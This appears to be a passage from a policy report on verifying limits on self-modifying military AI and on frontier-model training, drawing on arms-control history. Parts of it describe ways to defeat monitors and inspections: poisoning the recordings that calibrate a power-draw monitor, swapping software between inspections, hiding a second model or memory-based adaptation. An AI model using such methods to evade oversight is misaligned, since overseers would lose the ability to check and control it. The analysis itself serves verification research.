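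The waiting period would matter most if progress became very fast. Suppose a laboratory takes 180 days to build each new generation and must then wait 75 days before using it in research. The wait lengthens the full cycle by about 42%, to 255 days. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would make the cycle 105 days, three and a half times as long as it would be without the wait. The real delay would be shorter if engineers prepared data and equipment while they waited. The rule would need a clear test for a "much stronger" model, or a laboratory could release many small improvements and never have to wait.

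Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September call. But Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The charge has some force against costly assessments and resident evaluators, which a rich laboratory can afford more easily than a small competitor. It is less convincing against the waiting period, which would slow the companies with the strongest models and give others time to catch up. The leaders' support for the September call doesn't show whether he is right, since they could be worried about the danger and still hope to benefit from the rules.

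The effect of such a law on military AI would depend mostly on whom it covered. Amodei's plan is for frontier laboratories, so it would affect armed forces that buy their models. The wait would delay each later generation for these customers too. But it would restrict only the use of a model to build its successor, so a defence ministry could still receive the new model and use it to design weapons or write their software.

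A law on commercial laboratories would not automatically cover a government's own AI programme. The June memorandum allows American agencies to develop AI internally and orders them to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay". To pace military research too, lawmakers would have to name government laboratories in the law and give someone outside the defence department the power to stop a training run. Even then, the president could face pressure to approve a risky run because officials thought a rival was ahead. American law would not bind a Chinese or Russian programme, so pacing military AI would require an agreement between governments that covered state laboratories as well as companies.

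## Could inspectors detect forbidden self-modification?

Inspectors have no proven way to detect a weapon that changes its own software while in use. They could catch some changes by comparing files or examining captured drones, but a state that wanted to cheat could evade both methods. Training runs for the largest AI models are easier to detect because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

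### Why software is hard to inspect

Inspectors under older treaties could often measure what they were looking for. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons. There is no such physical difference between a drone with frozen software and one that can learn. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that even the ability to attack without an operator may be "just a setting" on a remote-controlled weapon.

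Inspectors could not settle the question by reading a weapon's software. The physicist Jürgen Altmann points out in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that armed forces would find such an inspection far too intrusive and could install a different version soon afterward. Mittelsteadt adds in *AI Verification* (2021) that even talented engineers cannot decipher much of the software that machine learning produces, and that a forbidden program could be in any part the inspectors did not see. A US national commission on AI concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended research to change that.

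These writers focus mainly on whether a weapon can attack without a person involved. Self-modification is harder to check in one respect, because a weapon could comply at launch and break the rule half an hour later. But a weapon that rewrites a file leaves two versions of it, which inspectors can compare.

### Comparing fingerprints before and after a mission

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file, so an army could give inspectors the fingerprint without revealing its code. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors keep fingerprints as records of approved software.

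Suppose an inspector approves a loitering munition and records the fingerprint of its target recogniser's file, which begins 3fa9. The munition then searches for a target, finds none and lands. The inspector copies the file again and gets a fingerprint that begins c07e. The mismatch shows that the file has changed, even if only one parameter among millions has moved from 0.4127 to 0.4128.

A fingerprint mismatch doesn't show what the change does. The recogniser may have adjusted to dust or started to accept trucks as targets. The fingerprint would also fail to match if engineers had retrained the system overnight, so the army would have to register the fingerprint of every version it approved. That is practical even for thousands of versions a year, since a computer can check the list.

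A matching fingerprint is much weaker evidence, because the targeting software could leave the approved file untouched and use a second model stored where the inspector didn't look. The munition could also train a copy in working memory, which is erased when the power goes off. Inspectors might find the stored model by fingerprinting every memory chip with their own equipment, but they would not find the erased copy.

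Behaviour can also adapt through stored memory while the parameters stay fixed. Suppose the munition keeps images of targets it has seen and scores each new image x as

score = f(x) + 0.5 × s(x)

where f(x) is the frozen recogniser's score and s(x) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between x and the closest stored image. The munition attacks anything that scores above 0.8. At launch the memory is empty, so a truck with a bulky load gets only the recogniser's 0.4. The munition then stores an image of a tank under tyres, which resembles the truck with a similarity of 0.9. The truck's score rises to

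0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85

and the munition attacks it. The recogniser's fingerprint is the same as before. Adding the memory to the fingerprint would not help much, because ordinary flight logs and video would cause a mismatch after every mission. A treaty could instead forbid targeting software to use anything stored during a mission, but inspectors would have to read the code to check this.

The third gap is that the software can be changed after the inspection. Technicians could load a learning version the day after the fingerprint is matched, then restore the approved one before the next visit. Mittelsteadt suggests fitting weapons with a device that regularly fingerprints the code and broadcasts the result, but describes it as theoretical. In wartime, the broadcast could also give away the drone's position.

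### Sealed records of each attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes using fingerprints to check what happened in an attack rather than what software a weapon contains. The proposed treaty would require a person to select every target and order every attack, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming projectiles.

The control station would record the video shown to the operator, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and commander. The army would keep this record. A "glass box", a sealed device with openly published hardware and software, would store only the record's digital fingerprint and the time of the command. A second glass box on the weapon would record when it fired. An international organisation would periodically collect the fingerprints, which reveal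 nothing by themselves.

If the organisation later doubted that a person had ordered an attack, it would ask for the original record and compute its fingerprint again. A match would show that nobody had altered the record since the attack, and the two times would show whether the command came before the shot. Altmann suggests waiting months before checking, until the information has lost its military value, and choosing some attacks at random. The organisation would look into others because a weapon reacted too fast or a swarm seemed to need more operators than the army had.

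This scheme checks human control, so if an operator approved each strike, it would miss a munition that had learned to propose trucks as targets. It could be extended to cover self-modification by having the weapon seal fingerprints of its parameters, memory and mission file at launch and again before each strike. Investigators could then see whether its search area had grown. A munition that explodes would have to send these records by radio first, as Altmann proposes for other attack data. Jamming might stop the records from arriving, and investigators could not easily tell whether a gap was deliberate.

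### Controls inside the weapon

A digital signature lets a chip check who approved a program, and a chip with secure boot starts only programs with a valid signature. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, already has this feature. Secure boot would keep a saboteur from loading unapproved software onto a weapon, but it would not restrain the weapon's owner, who holds the signing key. Inspectors could hold a second key, though few armies would let foreigners block an update during a war. Secure boot also checks a program only as it starts, so an approved program could still change its parameters afterwards.

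Read-only memory prevents a weapon from overwriting what is stored there. But a program can copy its parameters into ordinary memory and train the copy, and engineers would have to replace a chip every time they retrained the recogniser. Read-only memory is better suited to storing mission limits. Mittelsteadt proposes a short program, simple enough for inspectors to understand, that controls which commands reach the part that releases the weapon. If that program and the approved search area were stored in read-only memory, the program could block a strike outside the area no matter how the planning software had changed. It could not stop an attack on a truck inside the area, because it would depend on the recogniser to identify the target. Most current weapons would need substantial redesign to work this way.

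Chips such as the H100 can also report which program they are running by signing a statement that an outsider can check. But a weapon's owner has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to attack it. Ansari lists repeated breaches of the protected areas in Intel processors and continuing flaws in the versions for small devices. Even an accurate report would not reveal a second computer hidden next to the first.

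Some researchers want to enclose an AI chip together with a second processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that such a device in a drone could confirm which limits its programmers had set. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that if the device only reports, a state could stop the monitoring and break its commitments at any moment. A device that enforced the limits would give a stronger guarantee, but the paper calls this idea "still quite speculative".

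### Evidence from outside the weapon

Gubrud and Altmann expect a powerful autonomous weapon to need large-scale testing, which would be hard to hide. Observers at a test range might see a swarm respond faster than any operator could. They would have more trouble seeing it learn, because engineers can test learning indoors. Inspectors could show a munition the same images before and after a long flight and check whether its scores changed, but the owner could turn learning off for the visit.

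Wreckage from wars can also provide evidence. Ukraine and Russia have each fielded more than a million drones and lost a great many, and investigators can sometimes recover flight logs, images and software from them. Kallenborn recommends using this evidence to check whether a drone could attack on its own. It might also reveal learning, since different parameters in two drones from the same batch would mean that either engineers had updated one of them or at least one had changed itself. But military drones may encrypt or destroy their data, so investigators might rarely recover intact parameters from both.

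People who work on a forbidden weapon could also report it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but think their success would depend on how many people knew the secret and how loyal they were. Suppose each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 people in the secret, the chance of at least one report would be

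1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%,

but with ten it would be only about 10%. A large development programme may involve hundreds of people, while a hidden software setting may need only a few. Fear of punishment would lower both figures. Intelligence agencies could intercept orders or steal documents, but they may be unwilling to publish evidence that would expose their sources.

### Thousands of drones or a few data centres

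Inspectors could sample a large fleet instead of examining every drone. If one drone in a hundred had forbidden software, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such drone about 95% of the time, whether the army owned ten thousand drones or a million. But inspectors would have to recognise the forbidden software, and the army could keep those drones out of the sample. A drone could also do the learning on its own computer in as little as half a minute, by the rough calculation made earlier.

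Training a frontier model is much harder to hide. If a run takes 10²⁶ operations, and each of 20,000 chips performs an effective 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run lasts

10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 10⁷ seconds,

or about 116 days. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work on this scale, meaning thousands of chips over several months. They describe six largely independent layers of checks: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The aim is to confirm what a declared site is doing and to find sites that nobody declared.

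The best recent demonstration of a sensor is in Tom Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). A probe measured the electric current drawn by one Nvidia H200 chip, and a program learned the patterns of permitted work (running a model or sitting idle) and raised an alarm at anything different. During a day of testing, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden within permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

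The operator could defeat the monitor by corrupting the recordings used to set it up. In Kimpson's data, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of permitted work in one of the recordings completely hid another form of training. The monitor still detected ordinary, undisguised training and raised no alarm on permitted work, so it would have passed a simple check. The experiment used one chip and a small model, and the operator did not adapt to the monitor. It shows that the method can work, but not that it would work against a determined state at a site with thousands of chips.

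Other methods are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would capture all traffic in and out of a computing cluster for later checks. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that, in the meantime, physical access to data centres can often take the place of missing technology.

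| Method | What already works | What is still on paper |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprints | Routine use in ordinary computing | Access to all of a weapon's storage |
| Sealed attack records | The separate parts, including recordings of remote attacks | The complete scheme and tests of how states might cheat |
| Signed software and chip reports | Both, on commercial chips | Versions that resist a state that owns the chip |
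| Drone forensics | Recovery of parts, logs and images | A reliable test for learning in flight |
| Power sensing | Detection of hidden training on one chip | Use across a large site against an adapting operator |
| Network taps | Basic traffic capture | A device that rival states would both trust |
| Chip meters | Counters for engineers' own use | Counters that an owner cannot falsify |
| Inspections and whistleblowers | Long use in other fields | Their success rate against secret AI work |

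Even if inspectors could detect all training, they would miss much of recursive self-improvement (level 5 of the five). Thousands of copies of an AI researcher writing code would look like a model in ordinary use, which Kimpson's monitor treats as permitted. Small target recognisers need too little computing to attract attention. Ansari reports that companies have already trained models of up to ten billion parameters on machines spread across continents, so large models may also become easier to hide. Inspectors may also look in the wrong place. Early nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

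States also have reasons to keep inspectors out of data centres. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve companies, intelligence agencies and military programmes. Records that show whether a training run was legal could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power in a crisis. Better analysis worsens this problem, because a rival can infer more from the same data. States may then share less, which leaves more doubt about whether they are complying.

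### Is a rule worth having if nobody can fully verify it?

Altmann argues that honest states need verification as much as suspicious ones, because a state that fears its rival is secretly keeping forbidden weapons may keep some too, even if it would prefer to obey. Fujimoto and Benz also expect agreements on military AI to bring limited security without credible checks. In the low-risk version of the two-state game described earlier, the penalty for breaking the treaty would have to be ten times as large if inspectors caught only one violation in ten.

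However, states regularly respect some rules that have no compliance measures. Gubrud and Altmann give the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and fragments that X-rays cannot detect as examples. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They consider these agreements fragile, and the count doesn't show how many of them worked. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) finds that many successful bans cover weapons that were not particularly effective, so states gave up little by obeying.

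Few people on either side expect certainty. Mittelsteadt cites the standard of Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who wanted to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side its benefit. How much doubt to accept beyond that is a political choice. Daley recalls that in 1963 Washington asked for seven inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and Moscow offered three, and that neither number came from a technical expert. Opponents can always think of another way to cheat and call the agreement unverifiable.

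By Nitze's standard, a rule against learning in use could be worthwhile even with weak checks, at least for attacks on ground targets. Militaries could retrain those systems overnight, so they would gain little by cheating, and a few secret violations would probably not change the course of a war. Under the rule, engineers would still know what they may build, and whistleblowers would have something definite to report. The same checks might not be enough in electronic warfare, where cheating would give a bigger advantage.

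A limit on self-improving AI would need much stronger verification, because a single secret programme could give one state a large lead. Verification would also have to be timely. As Daley notes, inspectors give no warning if they discover a forbidden training run only after the state has copied the finished model.

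## What do earlier arms control agreements suggest?

Past agreements suggest that states could accept a ban on weapons that learn during use, because armies do not yet seem to depend on them. These agreements give much less reason to expect a lasting limit on self-improving military AI, because states have rarely given up a weapon that promised a decisive advantage, even when it endangered everyone.

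### When arms control works

In their 2022 study for CNAS, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared attempts at arms control since ancient times. They call an agreement successful if it restrains what states develop, deploy or use, even if a few states cheat. Whether states want an agreement depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and the risk of instability. For the agreement to work, the rule must be clear, armies must be able to obey it in a war, states must be able to see whether others obey it, and the number of states that have to agree must be manageable.

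Whether states give up a weapon depends mostly on its military value. Most states have given up chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, which are more horrible, because they are far more useful. Whether an agreement is legally binding matters surprisingly little. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, but they have kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, which has restricted exports of chemical weapons technology since 1985. In wartime, states are restrained mainly by fear that the enemy will respond in kind. If that is right, a non-binding framework from the Geneva talks could still be useful, but each side would have to be able to see what the other was doing.

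Scharre and Lamberth derived these conditions from the same cases they use them to explain. The conditions are a guide to what to look for, but nobody has tested whether they predict success.

### The one-hour limit on drifting mines

Sea mines were arguably the first autonomous weapons, since a contact mine explodes when a ship strikes it, without anyone choosing the target. Navies first laid them on a large scale in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Some broke loose and drifted down the coast of neutral China. The historian Richard Dunley recounts in *Mines* that the Chinese delegation to the 1907 Hague peace conference said these mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians.

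Britain wanted a ban, but Germany and the United States opposed it. The conference settled for restrictions, whose text the US State Department's Office of the Historian has published. A mine laid without an anchor had to become harmless within an hour of leaving its user's control, and an anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose. The one-hour rule limited how long a weapon could operate on its own, much like the forty-minute limit on loitering munitions in the earlier example, and was precise enough for engineers to test.

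Other articles weakened the agreement. One forbade mining an enemy's coast "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", so a navy could avoid the ban by claiming an additional purpose. States that lacked suitable mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention also applied only if every state in the war was a party to it, and no war since has strictly met that condition.

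Germany used mines from the start of the First World War with little regard for neutral ships. The British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, had called the mine "a hellish device", but by October 1914 he was ordering its use "on a Napoleonic scale". Dunley argues that the failure at The Hague was in one respect irrelevant, because each navy expected its enemies to use mines and had prepared to do the same. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, finds that the mining campaigns of both world wars showed how inadequate the rules were. Yet those rules are still the only treaty law on naval mines, according to *The Naval Minefield of Customary International Humanitarian Law*.

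Mines also let their owners deny responsibility, because nobody may know who laid them. Similarly, if a munition that learns in use carried out an unlawful strike, the army could blame what the munition had learned, and the explosion would have destroyed the evidence.

### Blinding lasers and preventive arms control

In 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol banning laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It is the best-known success of preventive arms control, which limits weapons before anyone deploys them. By 2015 no party had broken the ban and no state had used such a weapon in war, according to Crootof (2015) in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. China has proposed the protocol as the model for the ban it wants on weapons with five traits. Altmann (2020), in *Technology, Arms Control and World Order*, also finds preventive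 elements in the nuclear test treaties and the bans on biological and chemical weapons.

Campaigners want to repeat the success of the ban on blinding lasers. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, the Red Cross expected a blinding laser to cost no more than an ordinary rifle and warned that large-scale exports were about to begin. Experts at its meetings told the advanced military powers that their lead would last at most 20 or 30 years, after which their own soldiers would face the same weapon. This argument helped persuade armies that they would be safer if nobody had blinding lasers. It applies at least as well to software, which a rival can steal or imitate more quickly than a laser.

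Crootof replies that armies gave up very little when blinding lasers were banned in 1995. They can still use lasers to dazzle enemies temporarily and to aim, even if some people are blinded by accident. By contrast, autonomous weapons are already in service, hard to define, and uniquely effective where people cannot react in time. She lists twelve factors that favour a successful ban and finds that only one, pressure from campaign groups, clearly supports a ban on autonomous weapons. Sauer, who favours such a ban, also thinks the laser comparison "carries only so far", because autonomy has more military value and many civilian uses.

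These objections are strong against a ban on all autonomous weapons but weaker against a ban on weapons that learn in use. Armies could retrain weapons overnight instead, just as they could use dazzlers instead of blinding lasers. No weapon that learns in use is known to be in service, so a ban would still be preventive. But violations would be much harder to identify than laser injuries, and this is one of Crootof's factors that counts heavily against such a ban.

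Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on new weapons are more likely to last if, like the laser ban, they focus on what a weapon is intended to do, because negotiators predict technical details badly. In 1899 states banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters, which the ban did not cover. A ban on changes to a weapon's "learned parameters" could fail in the same way, since a munition with a frozen classifier can still adapt by comparing new images with stored ones. A ban on weapons designed to change which objects they attack without a person's approval would cover both methods, although inspectors would find it harder to prove a designer's intention than a changed file.

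An article in Just Security objects more broadly that bans on particular technologies rest on assumptions that can go out of date. For example, medical progress may disprove the claim that laser blindness is incurable. This is a reason to base a rule on human approval, which will still matter when today's learning methods are obsolete.

### The landmine ban and its recent losses

The landmine ban shows that states can negotiate a treaty outside the CCW when its consensus rule blocks them. After CCW talks had produced only modest limits, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments in October 1996 to return to Ottawa within fourteen months and sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 countries did so. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), which draws on the campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor*, reports that 94 countries have since destroyed more than 55 million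 mines. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it still seems to have influenced some non-members. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that for decades the United States produced no new landmines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none that the treaty prohibits until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. This supports the campaigners' claim that stigma also affects countries outside a treaty, though the United States also had little need for mines in most of its wars during that period.

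The treaty then lost members where the danger of war was greatest. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) reported that the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving in March 2025 because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left that December. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February (Brussels Signal, 2025). Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country at war withdraw.

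The land mine ban still binds 162 states despite five withdrawals, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The 6,929 casualties recorded in 2025 were the most in five years, but about half were in Myanmar and Syria, and the withdrawals came too late to explain that year's figure. Even so, the withdrawals expose a weakness in treaties that willing states make among themselves, because members next to a hostile outsider give up a weapon that their enemy keeps.

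A ban on learning in use would have the same weakness if Russia stayed out, and members could abandon it much faster. A state that leaves the landmine treaty must give six months' notice and then has to build or buy mines. A state that left a software ban could install the forbidden program on its drones overnight, perhaps before its notice had expired. But states might also see joining as less risky if they could restore the program quickly.

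*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) draws the opposite lesson from landmines, recommending regulation modeled on the CCW's mine protocol, amended in 1996, instead of a complete ban. The protocol requires some mines to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set period, much like the one-hour rule of 1907. The United States, Russia, China and India all joined it, but its limits were so weak that Canada and other countries then wrote the Ottawa treaty.

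### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the main example of an arms control agreement without inspectors. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because this test depends on purpose, genetic engineering did not make the ban outdated. States that suspect a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto.

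One of those members, the Soviet Union, helped to sponsor the treaty, then secretly expanded its programme after signing. Much of the work took place in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

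This history should lower expectations of whistleblowers. If about 30,000 people worked on the programme for the fifteen years before Pasechnik defected, that makes

30,000 × 15 = 450,000 person-years

for one major disclosure. The earlier estimate of how often insiders would report a secret weapon assumed one report in every 100 person-years. Smaller leaks would narrow the gap, and people in freer countries take less risk by speaking out. But many Soviet workers knew only their own part of the programme, and engineers on a secret AI project might be in the same position.

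Germs are a poor analogy for learning munitions. People who see a long-term danger in self-modifying weapons often draw the analogy because both germs and such weapons can change after release and spread beyond their users' control. But germs make copies that vary, and the variants that spread best become more common, whether or not anyone planned it. A munition doesn't copy itself. It adjusts its parameters by a method that engineers chose, and it stops when its battery runs out. The self-copying cyber agent that Dubber and Lazar describe is closer to a germ, but its copies would be identical unless its designers had built it to vary them.

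People can also patch software or order it to stop, which they can't do with germs. When the WannaCry worm spread in 2017, Microsoft had already published a fix, and a researcher halted much of the outbreak by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. However, the fix protected only computers whose owners had installed it, and a military agent built to survive would presumably not include a check that could shut it down. Software can also spread a change faster than any germ, since one munition could send everything it had learned to nine others within seconds. The comparison with biology is therefore most useful once owners have lost access to their software, because until then the danger is easier to correct than an epidemic.

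### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear arms control shows that states may only limit a weapon, and only for a time, even when it threatens humanity. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Scharre and Lamberth explain that the complicated treaties between Washington and Moscow could work because only two states had to agree, and because the rules covered what each built and deployed in peacetime, when there was less pressure to break them.

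Those treaties are no longer in force. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and the ban on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019. New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, could be extended only once. The United States and Russia extended it in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026, without a successor. Inspections under it had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

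The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five states to have nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. *Stanford FSI's Lethal Autonomous Weapons* predicts that this history will encourage states to develop AI weapons quickly so that they will be among the "haves" who write the rules. If so, a treaty that grants privileges to the leading states could speed up the race while it is being negotiated.

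Autonomous weapons resemble nuclear weapons more in the scale of the fear they provoke than in their technology. A nuclear bomb needs about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can look for the industrial plant needed to produce it. Autonomous weapons "require no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials", according to an open letter from AI researchers that Human Rights Watch quotes. Inspectors can count missiles, but Altmann points out that weapons made of software are so easy to multiply that numerical limits make little sense. The theft of an AI model is also harder to notice than the theft of uranium, because copying the model leaves the original in place.

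For recursive self-improvement (level 5 of the five), the comparison works better. Large data centres are the nearest equivalent of enrichment plants, and CNAS notes that advanced chips depend on a few suppliers that governments can control. But the physics of uranium stays the same, while AI developers keep finding ways to use less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take

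10²⁶ ÷ 2⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

in five years. A fixed limit on training would then miss it. Negotiators could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would bring more civilian work under inspection.

### How self-modifying weapons compare

| Rule | Military value given up | Clarity | States needed | Can others check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea mine limits, 1907 | High | Precise on time, vague elsewhere | All naval powers | Poorly | Failed from 1914 |
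| Blinding laser ban, 1995 | Low | High | Most advanced armies | Partly, from injuries | No known use in war by 2015 |
| Landmine ban, 1997 | Moderate, higher near Russia | High | Any willing states | Partly, from mines and stockpile reports | Large reductions, then five exits |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Uncertain | Fairly high, based on purpose | Nearly all | Poorly | Wide support and a huge secret violation |
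| US–Russian nuclear limits | Very high | Detailed | Two | Well | Deep cuts, but no treaty since February 2026 |
| Ban on learning in use | Low against ground targets, higher in electronic warfare | Fairly high | Dozens | Poorly | Untried |
| Limit on self-improving AI | Possibly decisive | Low | Few at first | Fairly well for large training runs | Untried |

A ban on learning in use seems closest to the laser ban in what armies would give up, and to the biological weapons ban in how easily they could cheat. Its prospects would worsen if learning began to win battles, as mines did in 1904. States that want such a ban therefore have a reason to negotiate before armies find out how useful learning is. Negotiating early is difficult, though, because an army that doesn't yet know a weapon's value may refuse to give it up.

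A rule against weapons that change their own mission limits (level 4) should be easier to accept, since few commanders want a weapon that doesn't follow orders. Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans have generally lasted longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, such as the early limits on submarines and bombing. On that evidence, a ban on all unapproved changes is better than the Geneva draft's ban on "significant" changes.

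Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons* favours several tiers of rules, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts some chemicals more tightly than others. Defensive guns at sea would face light rules, and weapons that use machine learning to attack people would face strict ones. Tiers would let armies keep the weapons they value most but would also give governments more boundaries to argue about. The landmine treaty combines a tiered approach with a ban that sounds absolute, since its definition excludes mines aimed at vehicles.

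States could avoid inspecting software by banning a physical type of weapon. CNAS gives the example of prohibiting all small armed drones, whatever programs they run, much as Cold War treaties limited missiles whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. Outsiders could check such a ban far more easily than they could inspect software. But armies now rely heavily on small drones, so they would give up much more than under a ban on learning.

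### A rehearsal for governing stronger AI?

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons partly because it could prepare states to control more advanced AI. In *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Jones (2020) calls governing these weapons an "early test" of whether states can cooperate on AI. A treaty would establish that people must keep control of decisions to kill and give rival powers practice in restraining a race. If states cannot manage that, Jones argues, it is "nearly impossible" to see how they would avoid a reckless race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

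Some historical evidence supports this. Scharre and Lamberth think the landmine ban probably helped bring about the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, and that each Cold War treaty made the next one more likely. Altmann similarly hopes that successful preventive bans would reduce tension and so help states govern the civilian risks of new technology. But in the historical examples, the later agreement covered a similar weapon and involved many of the same governments. A treaty on drones that the United States, Russia and China refused to join would give the leading AI powers little practice in restraining one another.

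Autonomous weapons may also be a misleading test of whether states can govern stronger AI. Dozens of countries can make these weapons, and inspectors would struggle to check their software. The most advanced AI comes from a handful of companies in a few countries and requires large data centres. Fewer governments would therefore have to agree, and they could check more, but they would also be giving up far more. Because the two problems are hard for different reasons, neither success nor failure in the Geneva talks would settle the question.

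A hollow treaty could even do harm. Governments might conclude that rules on AI are only for show, or point to the treaty as proof that they had dealt with the problem. Suppose the chance of a later agreement on stronger AI is 20% without a weapons treaty, 30% after one that works and 15% after a hollow one. If p is the chance that the treaty works, making it improves the odds only when

0.30p + 0.15(1 − p) > 0.20,

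which means that p must be above one third. These numbers are invented, but they show that the value of the precedent depends on the quality of the treaty. Jones calls the Biological Weapons Convention "net-positive" even without enforcement. That may be true of its effect on biological weapons, yet the Soviet programme also taught governments to distrust promises that nobody can check.

States can try again after an arms control agreement fails, however. The 1899 ban on gas projectiles did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War, but after seeing what gas did to soldiers, states agreed on a broader prohibition in 1925. In the Second World War, Germany never used gas against powers that could retaliate in kind. If a self-improving AI escaped control, states might not get a second chance, which makes it more valuable to practise arms control on less dangerous systems first. That practice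 would have to include what states find hardest, such as letting a rival confirm that approved software has not changed.
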